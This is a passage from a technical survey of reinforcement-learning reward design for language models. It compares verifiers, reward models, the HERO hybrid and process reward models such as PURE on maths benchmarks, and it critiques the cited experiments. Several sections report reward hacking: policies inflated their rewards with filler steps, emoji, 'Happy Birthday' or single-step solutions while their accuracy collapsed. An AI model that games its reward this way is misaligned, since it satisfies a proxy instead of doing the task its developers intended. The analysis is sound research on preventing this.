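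In GRPO, a penalty on one response also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose eight responses to the cookie problem include two correct answers, five wrong ones and one unfinished response that gets −10. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's mean reward is −1. The wrong answers are above that mean, so they get an advantage of +0.29 and training makes them more likely, while the correct ones get +0.58. If a correct answer earns 10 instead, the mean is 1.25, the correct answers get +1.46, and the wrong ones get −0.21. The size of the verifier's reward, which is irrelevant when there are only two reward values, therefore matters once a penalty adds a third.

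*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that as the penalty on one response in a group of K grows without limit, that response's advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K and every other response's advantage approaches +1/√K (using the standard deviation with K − 1 in the denominator). For a group of eight, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35. A very large format penalty therefore removes nearly all the information about which finished responses were better, whether that information came from a verifier or a reward model.

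Length penalties are harder to match, because trainers design them around a particular reward. Rufus-Air trained one model through a series of stages, so the stages are not separate experimental arms, but they show how the penalties come to differ. In the verifier-based reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues penalised responses for being longer than the shortest correct response in their group. In the final stage, which used a reward model, they lowered the scores of over-long responses only if those scores were positive. The reasoning-stage rule would not work with a reward model alone, because a reward model's scores do not identify which responses are correct.

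The rule for positive scores has another weakness, because Bradley–Terry training does not fix the zero point of the scores. The reward model they used gave preferred responses an average score of 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. Whether a long response gets the penalty therefore depends partly on an arbitrary zero point.

If only the reward-model arm has a length penalty, nobody can tell whether the reward model or the penalty made its answers shorter or less accurate. Adding the same penalty to the verifier arm distorts GRPO's advantages. Eight correct responses to a prompt would otherwise get identical rewards and zero advantage, but the penalty makes their rewards differ by length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even a tiny penalty into full-sized advantages for short answers. It is usually simpler to leave the length penalty out of every arm, set the same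 token limit for all of them, and report response length as a result. If one arm's responses keep hitting the limit, each arm needs a penalty that depends only on length and is scaled to the spread of its own rewards.

### A value model can bring in preference information

For the verifier runs in Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues initialized PPO's value model from a reward model. Their ablation compared two starting points, a reward model trained on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback and the DPO checkpoint, using six KL coefficients for each. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores across the benchmarks. However, a "verifier-only" arm built this way also uses information from a reward model.

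With λ = 1, the value model would only supply a baseline, and a poor baseline adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. But Tülu 3 uses λ = 0.95, so the final reward reaches a token 100 places before the end of the response with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Apart from KL penalties, almost all of that token's advantage comes from the value model's predictions. Training gradually fits these predictions to the verifier's rewards, but early in the run they still reflect what the reward model learned from preferences.

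The cleanest solution is to start the value model in every arm from the same checkpoint as the policy, with a new output layer. Judging by the Tülu 3 ablation, this may lower the scores somewhat. Starting it from the reward model in every arm is also consistent, but it gives even the "neither" arm some preference information, so the experiment measures only the added effect of using the reward model's scores in the reward. GRPO has no value model, so it doesn't require this choice.

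### Filtering can change the amount of training

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries with GRPO. They compared a binary reward, which checks whether the search found the answer, with graded rewards based on the search results. Some of the graded rewards also included a rubric score from a judge model. According to the main text, the policy, optimiser, rollout size and training budget stayed the same, so that any difference would come from the reward. According to an appendix, however, the trainer replaced zero-variance groups with new samples in the graded arms but not in the binary arm.

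The binary arm ran without resampling so that it would show how training stalls when most groups produce no gradient. Resampling would have hidden the stall. This choice is reasonable for measuring how a binary reward performs in plain GRPO, but the graded arms should then have run without resampling too. Because they used it, the comparison combines the effect of the reward with the effect of resampling.

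The arms could differ greatly in how much useful training they get. On samples from the untrained model, rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups under the binary reward, compared with 44.6% under one of the rubric rewards. At eight prompts per step, the binary arm would get about one useful prompt every two steps, while a graded arm with resampling could fill all eight places. Filling the binary arm's batch the same way would take about 123 prompts per step, compared with 18 for the rubric arm. An experimenter can therefore equalise either the useful prompts per update or the number of responses sampled, but not both.

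The search returned a passage with the answer among its top three results for 67.96% of questions in the binary arm, 71.94% in the graded arm without the rubric and 74.00% in the best rubric arm. The 6-point gap between the binary and rubric arms may be partly due to resampling, which the binary arm didn't use. Resampling doesn't explain the 2-point gap between the two graded arms, since both used it, but that gap comes from single runs. One more arm, with the rubric reward and no resampling, would have shown how much of the 6-point gap came from the reward and how much from resampling. It would also have taken much less compute than adding resampling to the binary arm.

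Some filters have no equivalent for a reward model. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues kept only groups whose mean reward was above 0 and at most 0.8. This removes prompts the model always fails or nearly always solves, but a mean of 0.8 doesn't indicate a solve rate on an unbounded reward-model scale. Even if a verifier filtered the prompts in every arm, the arms would train on different prompts as their solve rates diverged.

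An experimenter can filter the prompts once, using the starting model's solve rates, and use the same list for every arm. Running the filter again for each arm would produce different lists by chance. For example, Rufus-Air's coding stage dropped problems that the model solved in all four trial attempts, so a problem with an 80% solve rate had a 41% chance of being dropped. A saved list still favours the verifier a little if it leaves out prompts the model never solves, because a reward model, unlike the verifier, could have ranked the wrong answers to those prompts.

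### Shared settings, equal tuning or matched KL

Using one configuration for every arm takes the least compute, and it shows what happens when a team swaps the reward in an existing recipe. But the configuration may suit one reward better than another. If the settings come from a published verifier recipe, they were already tuned for the verifier, and the reward-model arm may perform worse for that reason alone.

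Giving each arm the same tuning budget is fairer to both sources. Each arm might get eight trial runs, covering four KL coefficients and two learning rates. This comparison is better for a team that will tune whichever source it chooses. But the best runs may differ in their settings as well as their reward, so the difference in scores no longer isolates the effect of the reward.

Every arm needs the same tuning budget. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of eight runs will be about 2.8 points above average and the best of four about 2.1, so the arm with more trials gains 0.7 points by chance. Choosing the settings on a development set, then training again with new seeds before the final test, removes this bias. The arms should also search the same range of values. In Tülu 3, the reward-model runs used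 KL coefficients no higher than 0.05, while the team tried values up to 0.15 for the final 8-billion-parameter verifier model. If the best value for any arm lies at the edge of the range, the experimenter should extend the range for every arm.

Another approach is to compare the arms at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against KL when they compared the two starting points for the value model. A reward with a larger scale will usually move the model further at the same β. The plot shows that difference on the horizontal axis, so readers don't mistake it for a better reward.

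Comparing arms at matched KL has its own problems. KL measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction, so a model that changed its style and one that changed its arithmetic can have the same KL. The distance also depends partly on the reward. If a verifier pushes the model more consistently than a reward model does, comparing them at equal KL removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. An arm with a constant reward should not move, so it never reaches a KL at which it could be compared with the other arms.

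A larger KL does not reliably mean more progress either. On GSM8K and MATH, the Tülu 3 team found that moving further from the starting model did not necessarily increase the verifier's reward. Average benchmark scores typically fell as KL grew, but in the experiment that tested adding reward-model scores to the verifier's, the run with the largest KL had the highest average. The ranking of two arms could therefore depend on the KL at which they are compared, so it is better to show the whole curve.

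A reasonable plan combines all three methods: a main comparison at shared settings with rescaled rewards, a small sweep of every arm over the same four KL coefficients, and a plot of every saved checkpoint's score against its KL. With four arms and one run per coefficient, the sweep takes 16 runs, and three new seeds for each arm at the shared setting take another 12. If the same arm leads in all three comparisons, differences in reward scale or tuning are unlikely to explain its lead, at least for that algorithm. Repeating the experiment under a second algorithm is a separate check. If the ranking changes with the KL coefficient, the experimenter should report the ranking at each value, because a single winner would reflect the choice of coefficient as much as the reward.

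## Whole-response scores: verifier, reward model and both compared

Few published experiments give each response a single score and change only its source, and hardly any include all four arms. In 2024, two teams added a learned score to a verifier's reward and found little or no benefit. HERO, a method published in 2025, combines the same kinds of score, with reported gains of up to 9 points over the better single source.

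### Adding a learned score in 2024

The Tülu 3 team ran PPO on GSM8K from an intermediate DPO checkpoint. One set of runs used only the verifier's reward of 10 or 0, and another added the reward model's score to it. Each set covered six KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. The verifier alone did better on GSM8K, and adding the reward model's score made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. The team advised against using the reward model's scores.

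Testing six KL coefficients strengthens this ablation, because adding a second score can have the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. But the team did not run PPO on GSM8K with the reward model alone, so we can see what the reward model adds when the verifier is present but cannot estimate the interaction between the two. Both arms also started with preference information, from the DPO checkpoint and probably from the value model.

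In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a learned score closer to the task, a correctness classifier. Adding it to a success reward, which is given for reaching the right final answer, changed little. This is not surprising, because when a program can already check the answer, a perfect classifier only duplicates the result and an imperfect one introduces errors. The classifier could still help by ranking answers within the right group or within the wrong group, since the verifier gives every answer in a group the same score.

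### How HERO combines the two scores

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, built HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization) around that kind of ranking. The verifier decides whether a response gets a reward near 0 or near 1, and the reward model moves it slightly up or down within that band. For each prompt, HERO separates the responses that the verifier accepted from those it rejected. Within each set, it finds the lowest and highest reward-model scores and rescales the rest between them:

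$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-a+2a\,u & \text{if the verifier returns 0}\\[2pt] (1-b)+2b\,u & \text{if the verifier returns 1}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon}$$

Here s is the reward-model score, a and b set the width of the two bands, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set a and b to 0.05 for training data with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for their other data.

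Suppose the model gives six answers to the cookie problem, two of them correct. With a and b at 0.05 and invented reward-model scores, GRPO would compute these advantages:

| Response | Verifier | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, A | 1 | 7 | 1.05 | +1.51 |
| Correct, B | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | +1.30 |
| Wrong, C | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| Wrong, D | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
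| Wrong, E | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Wrong, F | 0 | −3 | −0.05 | −0.81 |

The reward model scores wrong answer C above correct answer B, but HERO still places B well above C. With the verifier alone, both correct answers would get +1.41 and the four wrong ones −0.71, so the reward model makes only a small difference in a mixed group like this.

The reward model matters much more when all six answers are wrong, because the verifier alone would then produce no update. HERO's rescaling only shifts and stretches the scores, and GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or stretch, so the advantages are those the reward model alone would have produced, apart from the effect of ε. The narrow band limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

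HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight, which is larger when the reward-model scores for that prompt are more spread out. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight too, so the weight can affect training only if the code applies it after computing the advantages or leaves out the division.

### Four arms on three training sets

Tao and colleagues drew three training sets of 2,000 problems each from OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions. They generated a solution to each problem and checked its answer with a rule-based verifier. Problems whose answers passed went into the easy-to-verify set, and problems whose answers failed went into the hard-to-verify set. The mixed set has 1,000 of each. A correct answer can fail because the verifier mishandles its format, but wrong answers fail too, so the hard-to-verify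 problems may also be harder to solve.

The team trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. They first fine-tuned each on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then started every reinforcement learning arm from that checkpoint. The Qwen runs used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. One arm used a rule-based verifier, one used AceMath-7B-RM (a reward model for mathematics), and one used HERO. The fine-tuned checkpoint can serve as the "neither" arm.

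Four of the tests have easily checked answers: MATH-500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. For these, Tao and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight sampling seeds. The other two, HardVerify-Math and TextBookReasoning, have answers that rules often fail to match, so GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. The table gives the average accuracy on each kind of test for Qwen3-4B, with the interaction calculated as in the earlier example (both − verifier − reward model + neither):

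| Training data | Tests | Neither | Reward model | Verifier | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 48.2 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | −4.5 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 47.1 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 | +1.7 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 48.2 | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | +2.5 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 47.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 | −4.3 |
| Mixed | Easy | 48.2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | −4.2 |
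| Mixed | Hard | 47.1 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 | −1.7 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, beating the better single source by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Even in the top row, where the interaction is negative, adding the reward model to the verifier raises the average by 3.7 points.

### Reading the change of sign

With easy-to-verify training data, the interaction is −4.5 on the easy tests and +1.7 on the hard ones. Perhaps the model learns much the same thing from both sources about problems with simple answers, and different things about the rest. Limited room for improvement does not explain the pattern, because both signs hold when the effects are measured as proportional reductions in errors.

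But the same four models produced both results. They trained on problems whose answers the verifier could usually check, so the positive interaction probably doesn't come from the reward model giving credit for correct answers that the verifier rejected. Something the models learned from those problems would have to carry over differently to the two kinds of test.

The +1.7 also averages two very different figures, +5.8 on HardVerify-Math and −2.5 on TextBookReasoning. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, and each model answered each problem once. If the four scores were independent, sampling error alone would give the +5.8 interaction a standard error of about 6 points. The actual standard error is probably lower because all four models answered the same problems. But Tao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and variation between runs adds uncertainty.

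The choice of "neither" arm also affects the interaction, because the fine-tuned checkpoint used here had no reinforcement learning. If a random-reward run replaced it and scored 52.7 on the easy tests instead of 48.2, the interaction there would be zero. A similar gain on the hard tests would make the positive interaction larger. A better control could therefore remove the change of sign, even if every other score stayed the same.

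### Errors, stopping points and tuning

The reward-model arms trained on hard-to-verify and mixed data have identical scores on all four easy tests (79.6, 58.8, 39.9 and 42.1) but different scores on the hard tests. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on four tests, so one row probably contains a copying error. The duplicate scores appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version. At least one of the two corresponding interactions in the table above, +2.5 and −4.2, is therefore unreliable.

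The paper also mistakenly gives 47.4 as the hard-test score after verifier-only training on hard-to-verify data. That figure is the average on the easy tests. On the hard tests the model scored 54.2, well above the starting 47.1. The disappointing result was on the easy tests, where the average fell slightly, from 48.2 to 47.4. MATH-500 rose by 7.1 points, while Minerva fell by 10.4. A lack of usable groups would have left the model where it started, so a fall that large suggests that some updates pushed it in the wrong direction, perhaps because the verifier marked correct answers as wrong.

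The reward-model arm's score depends heavily on when training stops. Tao and colleagues also report training curves for the reward model alone on hard-to-verify problems. In a clear case of reward hacking, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. The main table gives 79.6% for the same kind of arm, so that score must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run. At step 150, the interaction would have been very large and positive only because this arm had collapsed. With easy-to-verify data, the reward-model run reached about 80% and stayed there.

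The curves also roughly show the evaluation noise. Before any training, the HERO and verifier runs should be the same model, yet they scored 72.8% and 69.2% on MATH-500. The main table averages its easy-test scores over eight seeds, which makes them more reliable than these single points, but it doesn't average its hard-test scores this way.

The combined arm also had more tuning. Tao and colleagues tried three band widths for HERO and reported the scores on what appear to be the final test sets, with no matching search for the single-source arms. This could explain part of HERO's lead, but probably not a 9-point gap.

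### OctoThinker gives a different pattern

OctoThinker started from much lower scores. HERO again had the best average in every row:

| Training data | Tests | Neither | Reward model | Verifier | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 33.3 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 | −2.3 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 27.0 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 | +0.6 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 33.3 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 | +4.3 |
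| Hard to verify | Hard | 27.0 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 | +2.9 |
| Mixed | Easy | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | +2.5 |
| Mixed | Hard | 27.0 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 | +1.9 |

Five of the six interactions are positive, compared with two of six for Qwen3-4B. The signs for easy-to-verify training data match those of Qwen3-4B, but three of the other four signs differ. A weaker model probably produces more groups in which every answer is wrong, and only the reward model gives an update for those groups. That would make the two sources more complementary, although the experiment's results do not include the number of such groups for each model.

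On both models, HERO's combination of verifier and reward model beat either one alone. The sign of the interaction was much less consistent, so neither the −4.5 nor the +1.7 can be treated as a general property of verifiers and reward models.

### Reward models, verifiers and judges in one setup

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a March 2026 paper from Meta, shares several authors with HERO. It compares more reward sources but never combines them. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on either 3,000 easy-to-verify or 3,000 hard-to-verify problems from OpenMathReasoning, using eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

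They compared ordinary reward models and verifiers with language-model judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a score. To train their own judges, they sampled answers from Qwen3-1.7B and had GPT-OSS-120B label them correct or incorrect. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce the labels. Only one of the judge's two versions sees the reference answer, which makes that version a verifier in the sense used here.

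The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

| Reward source | Sees a reference answer | Easy-to-verify data | Hard-to-verify data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| AceMath reward model, 7B | No | – | 36.1 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| General-verifier (model), 1.5B | Yes | – | 37.7 |
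| Trained judge, 32B | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained judge, 32B | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The rule-based verifier raised accuracy by 4.4 points on easy-to-verify data but only 0.5 on hard-to-verify data. The reward models helped little on either. Even Skywork's 2.1-point gain on easy-to-verify data comes almost entirely from one competition, HMMT24, where its score rose from 23.3 to 33.3. Without HMMT24, Skywork's gain is about 0.2 points and the rule-based verifier's is 4.7. Many HMMT24 scores look like whole numbers of problems out of 30, which would be odd for an average of 16 attempts and suggests that some come from a single attempt.

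Another reward model, Athene-RM-8B, lowered the average mathematics score substantially, to 29.8. But in a separate run on open-ended chat prompts, it raised the trained model's win rate in creative writing from 6.9% to 15.8%, the best result among the rewards tested there. The reward model in a four-arm experiment is always a particular one, and we can infer little about its value on other tasks from a weak result on mathematics.

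The judges did best, but they were also about four times as large as the reward models, had trained on answers from the same model they would later score, and had learned from a stronger model's labels. Size alone does not explain their lead, because an untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge reached 38.8 on the hard-to-verify data, while an untrained Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached only 35.7. Access to the reference answer made the trained judge roughly 10 percentage points more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but did not improve the model trained on the judge's scores. Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that the quality of a reward source can matter more than whether it is a verifier or a reward model.

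### Why the older and newer results disagree

Verifier recall, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, probably explains part of the disagreement. GSM8K answers are single numbers, so the Tülu 3 verifier should have missed few of them. For harder formats, Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems and compared several checkers:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
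|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based check | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, library version | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, version in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| AceMath reward model, scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |

The reward model accepted many correct answers that the rules missed, but it also accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. The paper is inconsistent about which version of Math-Verify it used in training, so the recall of HERO's verifier on problems like these could be 68.4% or 38.6%.

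Aggarwal and colleagues show that the choice of verifier can matter a lot when answers are complicated. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one dataset with mostly simple answers and another whose answers are equations, matrices and other mathematical objects. Training on the simple dataset gave average scores between 28.7 and 30.5 with three different verifiers. Training on the complicated one changed the score from 13.3 to 16.3 with Math-Verify, 9.5 with the small general-verifier and 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. A reward model would have much more to add to Math-Verify than to GPT-OSS-120B on the complicated dataset.

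A better verifier may therefore provide much of the benefit that HERO gets from its reward model. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rules with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a yes-or-no verifier on the mixed data, the trained model scored 58.0 on the easy tests and 63.3 on the hard ones, compared with 58.8 and 64.1 for HERO. But HERO's largest gain, 9.2 points over the rule-based verifier on the hard tests, came from training on easily checked answers, so the rules' low recall does not explain it.

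Tülu 3 and HERO also used different algorithms. Under Tülu 3's PPO, a prompt could still produce an update when all its responses got the same reward. Under HERO's GRPO, a prompt whose responses all got the same verifier reward could produce an update only if the reward model also scored them. Some of HERO's gain may therefore come from having more prompts that produce updates, rather than from better information about which answers are good. A verifier-only run that replaced these same-reward groups with fresh samples would help separate the two explanations.

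It is harder to establish whether the reward model ranks answers well in those groups. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, Tao and colleagues measured how often it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The average was 79% and the median 92%, though accuracy was close to chance in about 14% of groups. These results are reasonable, but they come from the groups in which HERO relies on the reward model least. The same test can't be run on groups where every answer is wrong, because they contain no correct answer to compare.

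The most direct explanation for the disagreement is how the scores were combined. Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two rewards, whereas the Tülu 3 team had used an unweighted sum. With 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight on the verifier, the easy-test averages were 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, close to or below the 58.3 of the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. Replacing HERO with the equal-weight sum as the "both" arm changes the HardVerify-Math interaction from +5.8 to −6.0, with the same verifier, reward model and starting checkpoint. An interaction measured in this kind of experiment therefore applies only to the formula used to combine the scores.

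## Step-level scores: process reward models with and without a verifier

Replacing a verifier with a process reward model changes two things at once. The score comes from a trained network instead of a check against the reference answer, and it arrives after every step instead of once at the end. If the process reward model gives better results, that may be because its scores contain more information, or only because the reward reaches the right part of the response.

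The placement of rewards matters because a token's advantage depends on the rewards that come after it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. If there is a reward after each step, the tokens in step 2 get credit for step 2 and later steps, but not for step 1.

Two extra arms would separate the effect of the reward's source from the effect of its placement. One would combine the process reward model's step scores into a single reward for the whole response. The other would use the verifier to reward each step, by sampling several completions from that step and counting how many reach the correct answer.

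A "process reward" is not always assigned step by step. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a reward that scores five parts of a fact-checking model's output, such as its reasoning and its final label. GRPO receives only the total score, so every token in an output gets the same advantage.

### Summing step scores pays for extra steps

Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards. Suppose a process reward model scores three answers to the cookie problem (the scores are invented):

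| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One correct step, then an error | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The same error, then four filler steps | 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, because every step with a positive score adds to the total. When the lowest step score is used instead, adding steps can never raise an answer's score.

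The minimum has the opposite weakness. A response that stops after "4 × 24 = 96 cookies" scores 0.9, the same as the full solution, and avoids the risk of a mistake in the next step.

### Step scores added to a success reward

Gao and colleagues found that a correctness classifier added little to a success reward, and they also tested step scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the process reward model's score after each step. To label steps for training the process reward model, they sampled eight completions from each step and marked the step correct if any completion reached the right answer.

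The number of steps and the response length both grew sharply during training, while accuracy fell. One response ended with steps that contained only an emoji or a word such as "nothing". The process reward model still scored these steps between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole response received a reward of 146.42. Even at 0.12 each, 42 filler steps receive more reward than a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

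$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

With η = 0.8, each filler step in the cookie example costs 0.2 instead of earning 0.6. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with K steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

When PPO adds these differences from step k onwards, everything cancels except r_k. So each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, and filler later in the response adds nothing to that credit.

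The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
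| Success + step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success + step scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The arms with raw and clipped scores used the same process reward model and placed the scores at the same steps, so their 19-point gap in greedy accuracy comes mainly from the formula applied to the scores. The gap is approximate because the raw-score arm collapsed and its result comes from the first of five epochs.

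With both repairs, adding step scores to the success reward raises greedy decoding accuracy by only 0.86 points. The test set has 5,000 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points before counting variation between training runs. The results on six models are more convincing, because adding the repaired scores raised sampling accuracy on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and greedy accuracy on five. But Gao and colleagues had no arm with step scores alone, so their experiment can't show how the two sources interact.

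### PURE: training on the lowest step score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

The worst step and every step before it share the same return, and later steps get none. To approximate this without changing the rest of the code, they multiplied each score by a weight and then added up the results as usual:

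$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. They used 0.1.

One of their examples is a response with three planning steps followed by six solution steps, scored 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the scores from each step onwards gives the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gives all six solution steps negative returns. Training on these returns teaches the model to plan and never solve the problem. When the scores are weighted with T = 0.1, the returns are about −0.66 for the first five steps, −0.58 for the next two, and almost zero for the last two.

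For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled individual steps as correct or incorrect. They then trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One arm used a verifier on every problem and another used only process rewards. The combined arm used process rewards on every problem and added the verifier's reward on a random 10%. All three used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

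| Base model | No further training | Verifier | Process rewards | Process rewards + 10% verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as the verifier, and on MATH-500 they reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the steps. The combined arm did best on every model, but its verifier checked only a tenth of the problems, compared with all of them in the verifier arm. It therefore isn't the "both" arm of a two-by-two design, and the usual interaction formula would mix two different amounts of verification.

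The combined arm's 53.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, which appears to have 40 problems. The combined arm scored 82.5% on it, and the other two trained arms each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, its lead over each of them shrinks to about 0.6 points on this model, but it still leads by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the other two models.

Another problem with the Qwen2.5-7B results is that the same five scores (76.2, 37.1, 41.2, 13.3 and 60.0) appear for two different arms. The main table lists them for process rewards alone, while a separate test of the temperature lists them for the combined arm, so one of the two rows is probably mislabelled.

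The arms also differed in learning rate, which Cheng and colleagues halved for the process-only runs. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the results don't show that every process-only run ended in reward hacking. In one, the verifier's reward (which the team logged but did not use for training) fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step from the question and the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution follows.

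With summed scores, both the process-only arm and the combined arm collapsed much sooner, at step 25. By step 80 they averaged about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The reward sources were the same as in the stable min-form runs, so the difference comes from how the method assigned credit to the steps.

Even the baseline can favor a particular number of steps. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score at every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one step by avoiding the blank lines that separate steps. Spreading the baseline over tokens removed this incentive.

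Training can also collapse with a verifier. In a combined run with doubled process rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the verifier marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### The same arms with two process reward models

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's three arms with three seeds each. They state that they varied only the reward source and kept the hyperparameters the same, which removes the difference in learning rate.

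The experiment compared two process reward models trained on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised model learned from the human labels. The unsupervised model learned to predict positions for the first error that scored well under Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These scores came from the probabilities Qwen gave to plus or minus signs placed after each step.

These are averages over MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, calculated from the paper's results. An asterisk means that at least one seed had to be scored at an earlier checkpoint, before reward hacking began.

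| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised process rewards | No score: hacked | No score: hacked | 45.8* |
| Supervised + 10% verifier | 47.2* | No score: hacked | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised process rewards | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised + 10% verifier | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

The 47.2 for Qwen2.5-7B covers only two seeds, because the other run failed before its first checkpoint. Leaving the three empty cells out of the table would make supervised process rewards look safer than they were.

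Both process reward models score every step and use the same min-form credit, so they differ in reward source. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the supervised model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, while training with the unsupervised one finished without signs of reward hacking.

Gadetsky and colleagues also tested whether this robustness came from the labels or from the way they trained the network. They used ordinary supervised training to fit a process reward model to labels generated by the unsupervised model. With this reward model, Qwen2.5-7B no longer wrote empty responses, but it exploited the reward in another way, by writing the full solution as one long step. This suggests that the labels largely determine which exploit appears.

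A process reward model that detects errors well may not provide a safe training reward. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, Cheng and colleagues' supervised process reward model averaged 57.5 and the unsupervised one about 48, but policies trained on the unsupervised model's scores were more robust. The two reward models were built on different base models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

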